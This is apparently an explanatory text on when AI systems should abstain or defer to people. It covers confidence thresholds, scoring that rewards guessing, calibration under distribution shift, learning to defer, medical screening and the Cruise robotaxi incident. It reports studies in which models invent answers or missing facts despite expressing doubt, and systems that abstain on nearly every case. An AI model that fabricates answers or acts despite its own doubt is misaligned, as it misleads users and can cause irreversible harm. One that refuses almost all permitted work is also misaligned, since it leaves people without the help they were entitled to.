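Language models can abstain by replying "I don't know", but they often invent an answer instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace part of this to how developers test them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a model with a 1% chance of being right gains 0.01 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". In Chow's terms, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0, so the confidence threshold for answering is also 0. Developers who choose models by these scores therefore favor models that guess. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, gave some, but its scoring guide could still rank "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

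Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test scores errors. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer gains 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. If L is that penalty, Chow's threshold L/(1 + L) equals t.

A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a target of 0.8 gives 4 and a target of 0.9 gives 9. The target of 0.99 for deleting the unrecognised directory gives a penalty of 99. Many researchers had used penalties, but usually without stating them in the question. The question then doesn't show how much caution is appropriate, and a model whose level of caution suits one hidden penalty does badly under another.

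Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested abstention on 4,326 short factual questions with four leading models of the time. They also tried to reduce errors by having the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This method looked harmful under ordinary scoring. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, fell from 71% right answers to 61%, even though its errors fell by more. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the method raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. With no penalty, the instructions told the model never to abstain, so the method picked the better of the two answers, and the score rose from 0.71 to 0.73.

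The models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering. This fits the earlier evidence that language models are overconfident. Even a penalty of 9 is much smaller than the 99 in the directory example.

Stated targets also leave out a skill that agents need, which is estimating the stakes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely give a confidence threshold and that the harm of an error depends on the situation. The maintenance agent isn't told that the directory is worth 990 points, so it has to estimate that value as well as its chance of being right.

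### An application to hospital records

*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies Chow's rule to agents that answer questions about intensive-care patients. The agent translates a question into SQL, a standard database language, runs the query and reports the result. It can report a wrong medication count as fluently as a right one. Some questions have no answer in the database, and the agent should decline them.

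A right answer or a correct refusal scored +1, declining an answerable question scored 0, and any other answer lost λ points. With λ set to 1, 4 and 9, Chow's rule gives confidence thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The researchers trained small separate models to assess the agent's reasoning, queries and results, rather than asking the agent how confident it was. They used past cases to turn the models' output into calibrated probabilities. One of these models checked for unanswerable questions and could stop the agent before it started.

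With a penalty of 1, the full system reduced the coverage of an agent based on GPT-4o from 84% to 55% and raised the accuracy of its answers from 54% to 69%. Its average score rose from 0.08 to 0.24. With a penalty of 9, the score rose from −3.02 to 0.03, but refusing every question would also have scored 0.03, because 3% of the questions were unanswerable. The system had almost entirely stopped answering, because its estimate exceeded 0.9 for only three of the 2,101 test questions.

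The results for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, with Chow's rule applied to its finished answers, show the same trade-off at each threshold.

| Penalty for an error | Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention rule | none | 84% | 48% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 38% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 17% | 86% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 3% | 95% |

Accuracy was above the threshold in every row, so the rule worked as intended. These models date from 2024, and a stronger agent would probably meet the higher thresholds more often. It might also be harder to monitor. Song and colleagues found failure easiest to predict in the weakest agents, whose records were full of error messages, and they warn that this signal may fade as agents improve.

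### The cost of abstaining too often

The main objection to abstention is that a system can avoid every error by doing nothing useful. With a penalty of 9, the GPT-4o-mini agent's right answers fell from about 40 per 100 questions to three. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) studied filters that screen prompts for attacks and other harmful content. They found that keeping errors to 15% on unseen datasets meant discarding roughly half or more of the filters' decisions.

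A high abstention rate can still be reasonable. In the 2026 tests by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the factual questions. When it was instructed to guess, it declined only 1.5%, and its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% while its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. By abstaining, the model had withheld about 6 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 56 wrong ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good. Ordinary scoring still ranks GPT-5-mini below the older o4-mini, which got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong.

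The most direct remedy is to subtract points for abstaining. The clinical score gives 0 for declining an answerable question, as if a doctor lost nothing by waiting. If a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining loses m, the confidence threshold for answering falls from L/(1 + L) to (L − m)/(1 + L). With L = 4 and m = 1, the agent should answer when its confidence is above 0.6 instead of 0.8. For the maintenance agent, m might reflect the harm done when a disk fills up overnight.

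Requiring a minimum coverage also prevents a system from abstaining every time, but it is dangerous when errors are irreversible. An agent that has to decide on 60% of directories must act on most of them even on a server where all of them are unfamiliar. Stating the penalty for errors in the instructions is safer, because the same model can then guess in a quiz and abstain on a server.

Developers can also reduce the need for abstention. They can improve the confidence score, so that the system withholds fewer right answers along with the wrong ones, and they can study the cases it declined. Schuster gives the example of a classifier that rejects a photo of a dog in the snow, from which its developers learn to add winter photos to the training data.

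A system can often give a partial answer too. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model unsure of a birthday could say "sometime in autumn" instead of inventing a date. Likewise, the maintenance agent could record that a directory holds 40 gigabytes of database files that nobody has opened since March, but leave open whether the directory is obsolete.

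## Whether abstention works on unfamiliar inputs

A confidence threshold protects a system only if the system's confidence falls when its accuracy does. Suppose the maintenance agent moves to a new kind of server, where it is right about only 70% of directories. The threshold of 0.99 prevents wrong deletions only if p drops below 0.99 for the directories the agent misjudges. In experiments, confidence falls under many kinds of shift, but often by less than accuracy does. Under some kinds, it stays the same or rises.

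### Overconfidence under distribution shift

Researchers had long expected neural networks to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Much of the early large-scale evidence came from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained classifiers on images, text and advertising data, then tested them on altered or entirely different inputs. They altered the images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths.

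The main measure was calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, the gap was 13 percentage points for the median distortion and at least 29 points for the worst quarter. Temperature scaling, a common correction, rescales a model's outputs by a single number chosen on held-out familiar cases. It reduced the two figures to 5 and 18 points. It worked well for weak distortions, but the gap grew as the distortions became stronger. On the shifted advertising data, the corrected probabilities were worse than the uncorrected ones.

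Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, did best overall. Their gaps on the distorted photos were 4 and 11 points. Five networks gave most of the benefit. But in a test on DNA from ten familiar and 60 unfamiliar classes of bacteria, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 0.9 or higher.

### Drift towards a constant prediction

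Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more encouraging pattern. As inputs become less familiar, a network's outputs often drift towards the best prediction it could make without looking at the input at all. This "optimal constant solution" is the value c that minimises the average training loss

(1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ),

where y₁ to y_N are the training labels and L is the loss function. For an ordinary classifier, c is the share of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, the classifier drifts towards giving each a probability of 10%, so its confidence falls. For a model trained to predict a number under squared error, c is the average of that number.

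The experiments used eight datasets:

- small photos with added distortions
- everyday objects redrawn as sketches and in other styles
- household objects shown as product pictures, photos, clip art and paintings
- animals of subtypes missing from the training data
- inanimate objects of subtypes missing from the training data
- skin images from patients in different countries
- blurred faces whose age the network had to estimate
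- Amazon reviews by new users.

To measure unfamiliarity, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. The more easily it could tell them apart, the closer the network's predictions usually were to the constant. This held for three loss functions and for both image and text networks. The results on reviews are weaker evidence than the others, because the researchers kept only test reviews that the model had misclassified, and models tend to be less confident about their mistakes anyway.

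The proposed explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce a weaker signal in the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. During training, the weights come to respond mainly to the few directions in which the training examples vary. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so the multiplication gives a smaller result, and the signal shrinks further in later layers. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input.

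Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage in networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet photo collection. In the digit and CIFAR-10 networks, they also calculated the output with the signal in a late layer set to zero, and it closely matched the best constant. They proved part of the explanation for a simplified type of deep network, in which training leaves each layer responsive to little more than one direction. The proof does not guarantee that the biases in this network match the best constant, which depends on whether the training examples nearest the boundary between classes have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

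These findings are compatible with those of Ovadia and colleagues, because confidence can fall and still be too high. If an agent's average confidence drops from 0.99 to 0.90 while its accuracy drops from 99% to 70%, it becomes overconfident by 20 points. An abstention threshold of 0.8 might let most of its errors through. Raising it to 0.99 would block many of them, but not those on which the agent remains nearly certain.

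### When the drift leads to caution

Kang and colleagues also tested whether the drift can make a system abstain. A right label earned +1, a wrong label −4 and abstaining 0, the same scores as in the inventory example. They compared two models on four image datasets. One predicted the reward for each action, including abstaining, and took the action with the highest predicted reward. The other was an ordinary classifier that chose the most likely class.

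With ten equally common classes, the average reward for always giving the same label is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

The average reward for abstaining is 0. As inputs become less familiar, the reward model's predictions drift towards the average reward for each action, so abstaining looks better and better. The ordinary classifier's predictions drift towards 10% for each class, and it still picks whichever class is slightly more probable. It almost never abstains, because "abstain" was never the right answer in its training data.

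Both models earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward model increasingly outperformed the ordinary classifier as the shift grew. It came fairly close to an idealised classifier calibrated on the unfamiliar images and given the best threshold. The ordinary classifier was a weak comparison because it had no threshold for abstaining. Under Chow's rule it would have abstained whenever its confidence fell below 0.8, so the same drift would have made it cautious too. Kang and colleagues expected other methods to do better than their reward model.

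The drift can also make a system reckless. If 95% of the directories in the maintenance agent's training data were obsolete, the average reward for deleting one would be −40, and an agent that drifts towards this average would leave an unfamiliar directory alone. But if 99.5% were obsolete, the average reward would be +5, and the agent would drift towards deletion. A classifier's p would similarly drift towards 0.995, which is above the threshold of 0.99. Developers can check for this in advance by working out which action the system would choose if it ignored its input.

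The drift also has exceptions. Kang and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a classifier. The altered images were less familiar than the originals, but they produced larger internal signals and predictions further from the constant. This may be because the alterations push an image towards the directions the weights respond to.

An accidental change can have the same effect. When Kang and colleagues blurred photos of faces, an age-estimating network's predictions drifted towards a constant. When they added speckled noise, the predictions moved away from the constant towards higher ages, perhaps because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. They could not say in general when the drift occurs or how strong it will be, and they did not test tasks with several steps. They studied only inputs with many dimensions, such as images and text. The earlier formula has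 a single input, a directory's age, and its predictions move away from a constant as that input becomes less familiar.

### Certified thresholds in nine shifted environments

An October 2026 study tested abstention in language models that choose from a list of options. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, set thresholds with a conformal-style guarantee that at most 10% of answers would be wrong. Since such guarantees do not cover unfamiliar cases, the researchers then counted how often the limit failed in nine shifted environments:

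- three new subject areas: requests from bank customers with 77 possible labels, financial tweets with 20 topics, and exam questions
- two sets of news stories in which some topics were much more common than others
- one set of requests in which half fitted none of the specific options
- three changes to the list of options: a new order, new wording, and an extra option almost identical to an existing one.

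The researchers trained each of two models three times and tested each trained version in nine environments, which gave 27 tests per model. In the table, a violation is a test in which more than 10% of the answers were wrong. Coverage and selective risk are averages over the nine environments.

| Method | Smaller model: coverage | Selective risk | Violations | Larger model: coverage | Selective risk | Violations |
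|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Learned uncertainty score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 of 27 | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 of 27 |

The learned score combined the highest probability with other signals, such as its lead over the second-highest and the number of options. The researchers fitted the score to familiar tasks and to two shifted datasets not used in the tests. The learned score made the guarantee much more reliable for the smaller model. The full system added further signals and a check for unfamiliar inputs, but did not clearly improve on the simpler score. Five of the larger model's six violations came from a single training run, so a developer who tested only one of the other runs might have thought the system was safe.

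The average risk was below 10% in five of the six cases in the table, although every method had violations. With a stricter limit of 5%, the full system had no violations, but only because it had too little data to certify such a low error rate and so answered almost nothing. Its coverage in the shifted environments was 0% for the smaller model and 1.4% for the larger one.

Thresholds were not useful on the bank requests and financial tweets. Even among the smaller model's most confident 5% of decisions, 30–60% were wrong. No cut-off that let the model answer a reasonable number of cases could meet a 10% error limit. The certified systems abstained on almost every case, which was safe but left almost all the work undone.

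Exam questions were more dangerous, because the models often answered them wrongly with high confidence. In a simulated stream of cases that switched from familiar tasks to exam questions, the larger model, using the learned score, answered 66.5% of the questions, and 16% of its answers were wrong. Tightening the threshold after an alarm reduced the error rate only to 12.5%.

In a separate test, Saeed and colleagues removed the right option from the list, so every remaining answer was wrong. The full system abstained on only about 40% of these cases. For the larger model, the rate varied from 14% to 72% between training runs. The dog-breed classifier had the same problem when shown a photo of a cat.

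The full system's violations fell to three and two when it used the stricter of two thresholds, one set on familiar data and the other on the two extra shifted datasets. This rule also lowered the larger model's coverage from 60.1% to 52.7%. The researchers found the rule only after looking at their results, so it needs a fresh test. The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may make fewer confident errors.

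### Detecting unfamiliar inputs directly

Outlier checks, also called out-of-distribution detectors, test directly for unfamiliar inputs. Many use a trained classifier. Some flag an input when the classifier's confidence in its predicted label is low, and others when the input's features, the classifier's internal description of it, are far from those of the training examples.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither approach tests whether an input comes from a new source. A familiar input can be ambiguous, and an unfamiliar one can resemble a known class in every feature the classifier has learned. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, so it never needed to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When they showed it dogs, a standard feature-based detector scored 0.537 at separating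 them from familiar inputs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

A better way of measuring distance cannot fully solve this problem. Li and colleagues gave a simple detector examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector would not have. The detector used features from four networks trained on ImageNet, but it still could not clearly separate the two groups on the harder datasets. Choosing the most useful features for one kind of unfamiliar image improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average, but could make detection of another kind worse. Larger models, ensembles and training on sample outliers did not remove the underlying problem either.

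Detectors still work well on many standard tests. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that several detectors reliably separated CIFAR-10 photos from various unfamiliar images, but the kind of unfamiliarity was hard to tell from their scores. Flipped photos and photos altered to fool a classifier scored close to familiar ones, while images of butterflies and handwritten digits scored as more novel. A low novelty score may therefore reflect either a harmless change or a harmful one that someone has disguised.

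Unfamiliarity also predicts errors poorly. Saeed and colleagues measured each input's distance from familiar inputs and used that alone to predict mistakes. Distance scored 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger one, on the same scale from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect. Some unfamiliar tasks were easy, and some hard exam questions resembled familiar ones. Adding distance to the researchers' risk score increased the number of violations across three risk limits from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger one.

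An agent facing an irreversible action might still stop at every input its detector flags as unfamiliar, since a needless stop usually does little harm compared with a mistake that can't be undone. But a detector that misses the dog among the cats would also miss a live database stored in the format of a cache.

### When only the frequencies change

Some shifts are not visible in any single input. Suppose the maintenance agent moves to a server where directories look the same as before but are more often in use. If the odds that a directory is in use are ten times higher, p should fall from 0.995 to about 0.952, and the expected value of deletion should fall from +5 to −38. But the agent's confidence stays at 0.995 because the directory looks the same.

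In tests by Saeed and colleagues, alarms based on confidence or distance detected such shifts in at most 1% of streams. A simple check that compared how often the model chose each label with the usual frequencies detected 95% of the strongest shifts for the smaller model and 99% for the larger one. It needed about 36 cases to do so, and an agent might delete many directories in that time. The shift did not reduce accuracy in these tests, but it could still turn a good decision into a bad one when some errors are worse than others.

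### Questions with missing information

A request can look ordinary but lack a fact needed to answer it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight. The maintenance agent would have the same problem if someone told it to delete "the old project folder" and two folders fitted the description.

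Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions omit a necessary fact, are unclear, or rest on a false assumption. Others have no known answer, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. The researchers also included answerable questions to catch models that decline too often. They counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification, or pointed out the problem. They used a language model to classify the responses, and its classifications matched those of human judges 88% of the time.

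The researchers tested 20 models. The table gives results for five of them, including two reasoning models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and the ordinary models they are based on.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Share of unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 46% |
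| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, reasoning version of Qwen2.5 32B | 80% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |

Reasoning training raised accuracy slightly but reduced abstention by an average of 24 percentage points. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, where reasoning models usually do best. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters declined 66%, 64% and 68% of the unanswerable questions. The models rarely declined answerable questions on most datasets.

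The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards the models for definite answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models carry internal information about whether a problem has a solution but often fail to use it to abstain. Part of the problem is therefore that the models don't act on their doubt. Instructions describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

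The problem persists in newer models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth et al., 2026) tested reasoning models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. All abstained less reliably than people did, although the instructions warned them that information might be missing. The models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but continued reasoning anyway. Training four small models with a reward that penalised reasoning beyond this point improved abstention by 14.7% on average. The training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of question.

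Models also often fail to abstain on questions about recent events. *DeclineCraft* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS 120B, without a search tool, tried to answer most questions about material newer than its training data. Its accuracy was only 19.8%, the highest of the models tested. Across all the models, 32.4% of responses rejected the question's premise instead of admitting ignorance. A maintenance agent that makes this kind of mistake might report that no program uses a directory when it does not know about a new program that does.

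### Which shifts confidence scores survive

A system's confidence is most useful for deciding when to abstain if a shift visibly disrupts the patterns the system has learned, and least useful if the new case keeps those patterns but their meaning has changed.

| Kind of shift | Directory example | Likely effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged or distorted input | Garbled file names | Usually falls, but often by less than accuracy |
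| New version of a known type | A cache made by new software | Often falls |
| New type that shares learned features | A live database in a cache format | May stay high |
| Change in frequencies | A server where more directories are in use | Stays the same |
| Missing information | Two folders fit the instruction | The agent may express doubt and still act |
| Deliberate disguise | Valuable files made to look like a cache | May rise |

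A low p is therefore a good reason not to delete an unfamiliar directory, but a high p is weak evidence that deletion is safe. Better calibration on familiar directories does not change this, so the agent still needs evidence from outside its training.

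## Deferring to a person, and what the system does while it waits

An agent that abstains from deleting the unrecognised directory leaves the disk as full as before. It could instead defer by passing the decision to a person or another system. An administrator may know at once what the directory is for. Whether asking helps depends on how likely the administrator is to be right about this directory, and on what happens before the answer arrives.

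### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives abstention a fixed loss, regardless of who handles the case next. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaces this constant with the loss from the next decision-maker's answer, and calls the approach "learning to defer". The two approaches coincide if that person's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for someone who never makes a mistake. The paper gives the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but often misses the kind without pigment. A model that abstains when its confidence is low would pass such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should answer anyway.

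Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the best rule for tasks in which all errors count equally. The system should defer if

P(reviewer is right | x) ≥ max P(y | x),

where x is what the model observes about the case and the maximum is over the possible labels y. Suppose the maintenance agent is labelling directories for the inventory, and its best label has a probability of 0.7 for each of two directories. The administrator is right about 95% of project folders but only 60% of folders with instrument data. The agent should pass on a project folder and label the instrument data itself, whereas Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8 would treat them alike. If asking has a cost c, measured as a fraction of the loss from an error, the reviewer's probability has to exceed the model's by at least c.

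The system has to learn a classifier h, which picks a label, and a rejector r, which is 1 if the reviewer should answer and 0 otherwise. Together they should minimise the error rate of the whole team,

E[(1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y}],

where y is now the right label, m is the reviewer's label, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. This quantity is hard to minimise directly. Mozannar and Sontag therefore give the network an extra output for "defer" and train it on past cases for which they have both the right label and the reviewer's. The outputs q add up to 1, and the training loss for each case is

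−log q_y(x) − 1{m = y} log q_defer(x).

The first term rewards a high output for the right label, and the second rewards a high output for "defer", but only on cases the reviewer got right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the ideal solution follows the rule above. If the best label has a probability of 0.8 and the reviewer is right with probability 0.95, the ideal outputs are 0.41 (0.8/1.95) for the label and 0.49 (0.95/1.95) for "defer", so the system defers.

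Training a classifier jointly with the rejector, which chooses the cases to hand over to a person, lets a simple classifier specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases that no single straight-line boundary can handle, with an expert who is perfect on the larger group. A classifier trained alone fits both groups badly, while one trained jointly with the rejector learns to handle the smaller group and leaves the rest to the expert. Such a classifier may be worse than an ordinary one on the cases it has learned to hand over, so it should not decide them itself when nobody replies.

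### What a question is worth

The agent can delete the unrecognised directory, leave it alone or ask the administrator. Suppose that the agent loses 1 point for taking the administrator's time, the administrator is always right, and the agent follows the answer. Apart from that point, the agent gains 10 if the directory is obsolete and loses nothing if it is in use, so asking has an expected value of 10p − 1.

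Asking beats leaving the directory alone if p is above 0.10. It beats deleting if 10p − 1 is greater than 1000p − 990, which means p is below 989/990, or about 0.999. The agent should therefore leave the directory alone when p is below 0.10, ask when p is between 0.10 and 0.999, and delete without asking when p is higher. Being able to ask raises the threshold for deleting from 0.99 to 0.999. At p = 0.995, for example, deleting is worth 5 points on average, but asking is worth almost 9, because the agent gives up 1 point to avoid a 0.5% chance of losing 990.

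Real administrators make mistakes. If this one errs 5% of the time, whether or not the directory is in use, asking has an expected value of

0.95 × 10p − 0.05 × 990(1 − p) − 1 = 59p − 50.5.

| p | Leave alone | Delete | Ask a perfect reviewer | Ask a reviewer who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −940 | −0.5 | −47.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −490 | 4 | −21 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −90 | 8 | 2.6 |
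| 0.995 | 0 | 5 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| 0.9995 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 8.5 |

At p = 0.5, asking and obeying this reviewer is worse than doing nothing, because one time in forty the directory is in use and the reviewer approves its deletion anyway. Asking is the best option only when p is between about 0.86 and 0.998. An agent that treats the answer as evidence instead of an order also has no reason to ask at p = 0.5. If the reviewer declares the directory obsolete, p rises to 0.95, which is still too low for the agent to delete it.

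If both kinds of error are equally common, asking at p = 0.5 is worthwhile only when the reviewer is wrong less than 0.8% of the time. A much less accurate reviewer can still help if nearly all the errors are refusals of safe actions. Suppose the administrator wrongly blocks 10% of safe deletions but approves only 0.1% of harmful ones. The overall error rate at p = 0.5 is about 5%, but asking is worth +3 points, compared with −21 if the error rate were 5% for both kinds of deletion. Reviewers who refuse whenever they are unsure therefore protect the system far better than equally accurate reviewers who give their best guess.

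These calculations need the administrator's error rate for this particular directory, which the agent may have no way to estimate. An administrator who is right about 99.9% of ordinary caches may be guessing about a format that nobody on the team has seen, while the colleague who created the directory would know. Deferral also depends on the agent's estimate of p, so an agent that wrongly assigns p = 0.9999 to a live database will not ask anyone.

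### Evidence from medical screening

The best-known medical test of deferral is CoDoC, a system that Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) present in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. CoDoC takes an existing diagnostic model's confidence score and uses past cases with similar scores to estimate whether the model or the clinicians are more likely to be right. It then uses the model's answer or defers to the clinicians. Hospitals can add it without retraining the diagnostic model.

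The researchers tested CoDoC on old scans, using the decisions that doctors had made at the time. One test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two doctors read each scan and a third may settle disagreements. If CoDoC had chosen which scans to defer to this process, the screening programme would have found the same share of cancers while recalling 41 women per 1,000 for further tests instead of 48. Doctors would have made 0.7 readings per case instead of 2.1. Because the doctors' decisions had already been made, the test could not show whether doctors perform differently when they receive only the cases CoDoC defers.

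Deferral helped less in tuberculosis screening. On chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, CoDoC improved three of five commercial models but not the two most accurate. Dvijotham and colleagues fitted a very flexible rule to the test answers to find out whether a better rule could have helped, but even this barely improved on the two models alone. The radiologists were less accurate than all five models, and the top two models' confidence scores barely indicated which cases a radiologist would judge better.

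The researchers also tested what happens when the patients or doctors change. At an American screening centre, a mammogram model was less accurate because the patients and equipment differed from those in its training data. CoDoC still cleared 3.2 percentage points more of the healthy women than the centre's radiologists did, with no meaningful loss in cancers found and 55% fewer readings. It also improved on every doctor in a group whose decisions it had not learned from. But the researchers had first retuned the deferral rule on 8,783 cases from the new centre, and an agent facing an unknown kind of directory has no such local examples.

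A more recent study, *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* by Sarah Verboom and colleagues (published in 2025 in the journal of RSNA, a society of radiologists), used a simpler rule. A model cleared or recalled a woman only if it was confident, and two radiologists read all the other scans. The study used 41,469 mammograms taken between 2003 and 2018, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Healthcare in Europe reports that the combined system found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 scans and recalled about 24 women per 1,000, close to the results of two radiologists reading every scan. Radiologists still had to read 61.9% of the scans, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025).

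This is closer to Chow's rule than to learning to defer, because the system uses only the model's confidence and does not estimate how well the radiologists would do on each scan. It works here because two radiologists are a good fallback for nearly any mammogram. Both studies concern familiar kinds of scan, and neither involves an irreversible action, although missing a cancer can come close to being one.

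### When the reviewer's accuracy changes

Most deferral systems treat the reviewer's accuracy as fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study by Alshabibi and colleagues in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of cancer-free mammograms in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. The paper proposes comparing the model's accuracy with the reviewer's current accuracy. During training, the proposed system learns how the reviewer's accuracy usually changes over time. It also tracks whether the reviewer's recent answers were right, when that information is available.

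The researchers tested the system with simulated reviewers whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real people labelling photos. For the person whose accuracy dropped most sharply, the model and reviewer together were right 93.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% under a fixed rule. The gains for the other two were about 2 and 1 percentage points. Replaying the three people's actual answers gave similar gains, although the smallest could have been due to chance. The system also did better on chest X-rays, but in that test the researchers had exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to compare.

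Asking a reviewer many questions can make their answers less reliable. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual number. In the paper's simulations, a reviewer's accuracy depends on how many cases the system has already passed on. In one profile, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% as the reviewer warms up, then falls towards 70%. Unnecessary questions early on can therefore make later answers to important questions less reliable. A system trained to take this workload into account was more accurate than fixed rules that deferred equally often. The simulated reviewers did not recover during a session, though real ones might after a break.

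In both designs, the model takes over more cases as the reviewer tires. That is sensible for labelling photos, where one of them has to answer and the model may now be the better choice, but it can be dangerous for deletions. Suppose p is 0.5 and the administrator's error rate rises from 0.5% in the morning to 2% in the evening. The value of asking falls from +1.5 to −6, and deleting without asking is still worth −490, so the agent should leave the directory alone until the morning.

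Mou and colleagues point out that a system that stops deferring cases to a reviewer cannot detect when that reviewer has recovered, because it sees the reviewer's work only on the cases it passes on. Such a system also cannot detect its own mistakes if only a reviewer can reveal them.

### When the fallback action does harm

A fallback action is what the system does when it abstains or waits. Many proposals assume that this action is safe. Conroy (2022), in *Ask a Techspert*, interviewed a Google engineer who called deferring to human experts "the safest course of action" for algorithms in both skin diagnosis and comment moderation. Cases in those fields can usually wait for an expert, but a car in traffic has to do something in the meantime, even if it only stands still.

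On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, another car struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with her pinned underneath, as Fortune (2024) reported. The taxi dragged her 20 feet and severely injured her. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the taxi pulled over because it had failed to detect where the woman was and had misjudged both which part of it had hit her and its own position.

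Pulling over was a precaution, since a stopped car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. In the recall notice, Cruise described the defect as pulling out of traffic "instead of remaining stationary" and said a car with the new software would have stayed where it was. The American road safety regulator quotes the notice in its closing report on the investigation (NHTSA, 2025).

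The fallback failed because the car chose it using the same faulty picture of its surroundings that made a fallback necessary. Choosing between stopping and pulling over is also a decision under uncertainty, and the possible errors are not equally harmful. If a person might be under the car, moving can do far more harm than blocking a lane for a few minutes. An unexplained collision is also a good reason to doubt the system's other readings.

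The maintenance agent could make a similar mistake. Suppose it asks about the directory and, while waiting, moves it to an archive disk to free space. If a payment program is writing to the directory, the program may crash and lose the transactions in progress. Leaving the directory in place would have been safer, even though moving it looks cautious because someone can move it back.

### When many systems ask at once

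Staying put can also do harm, particularly when many systems do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets and blocked traffic.

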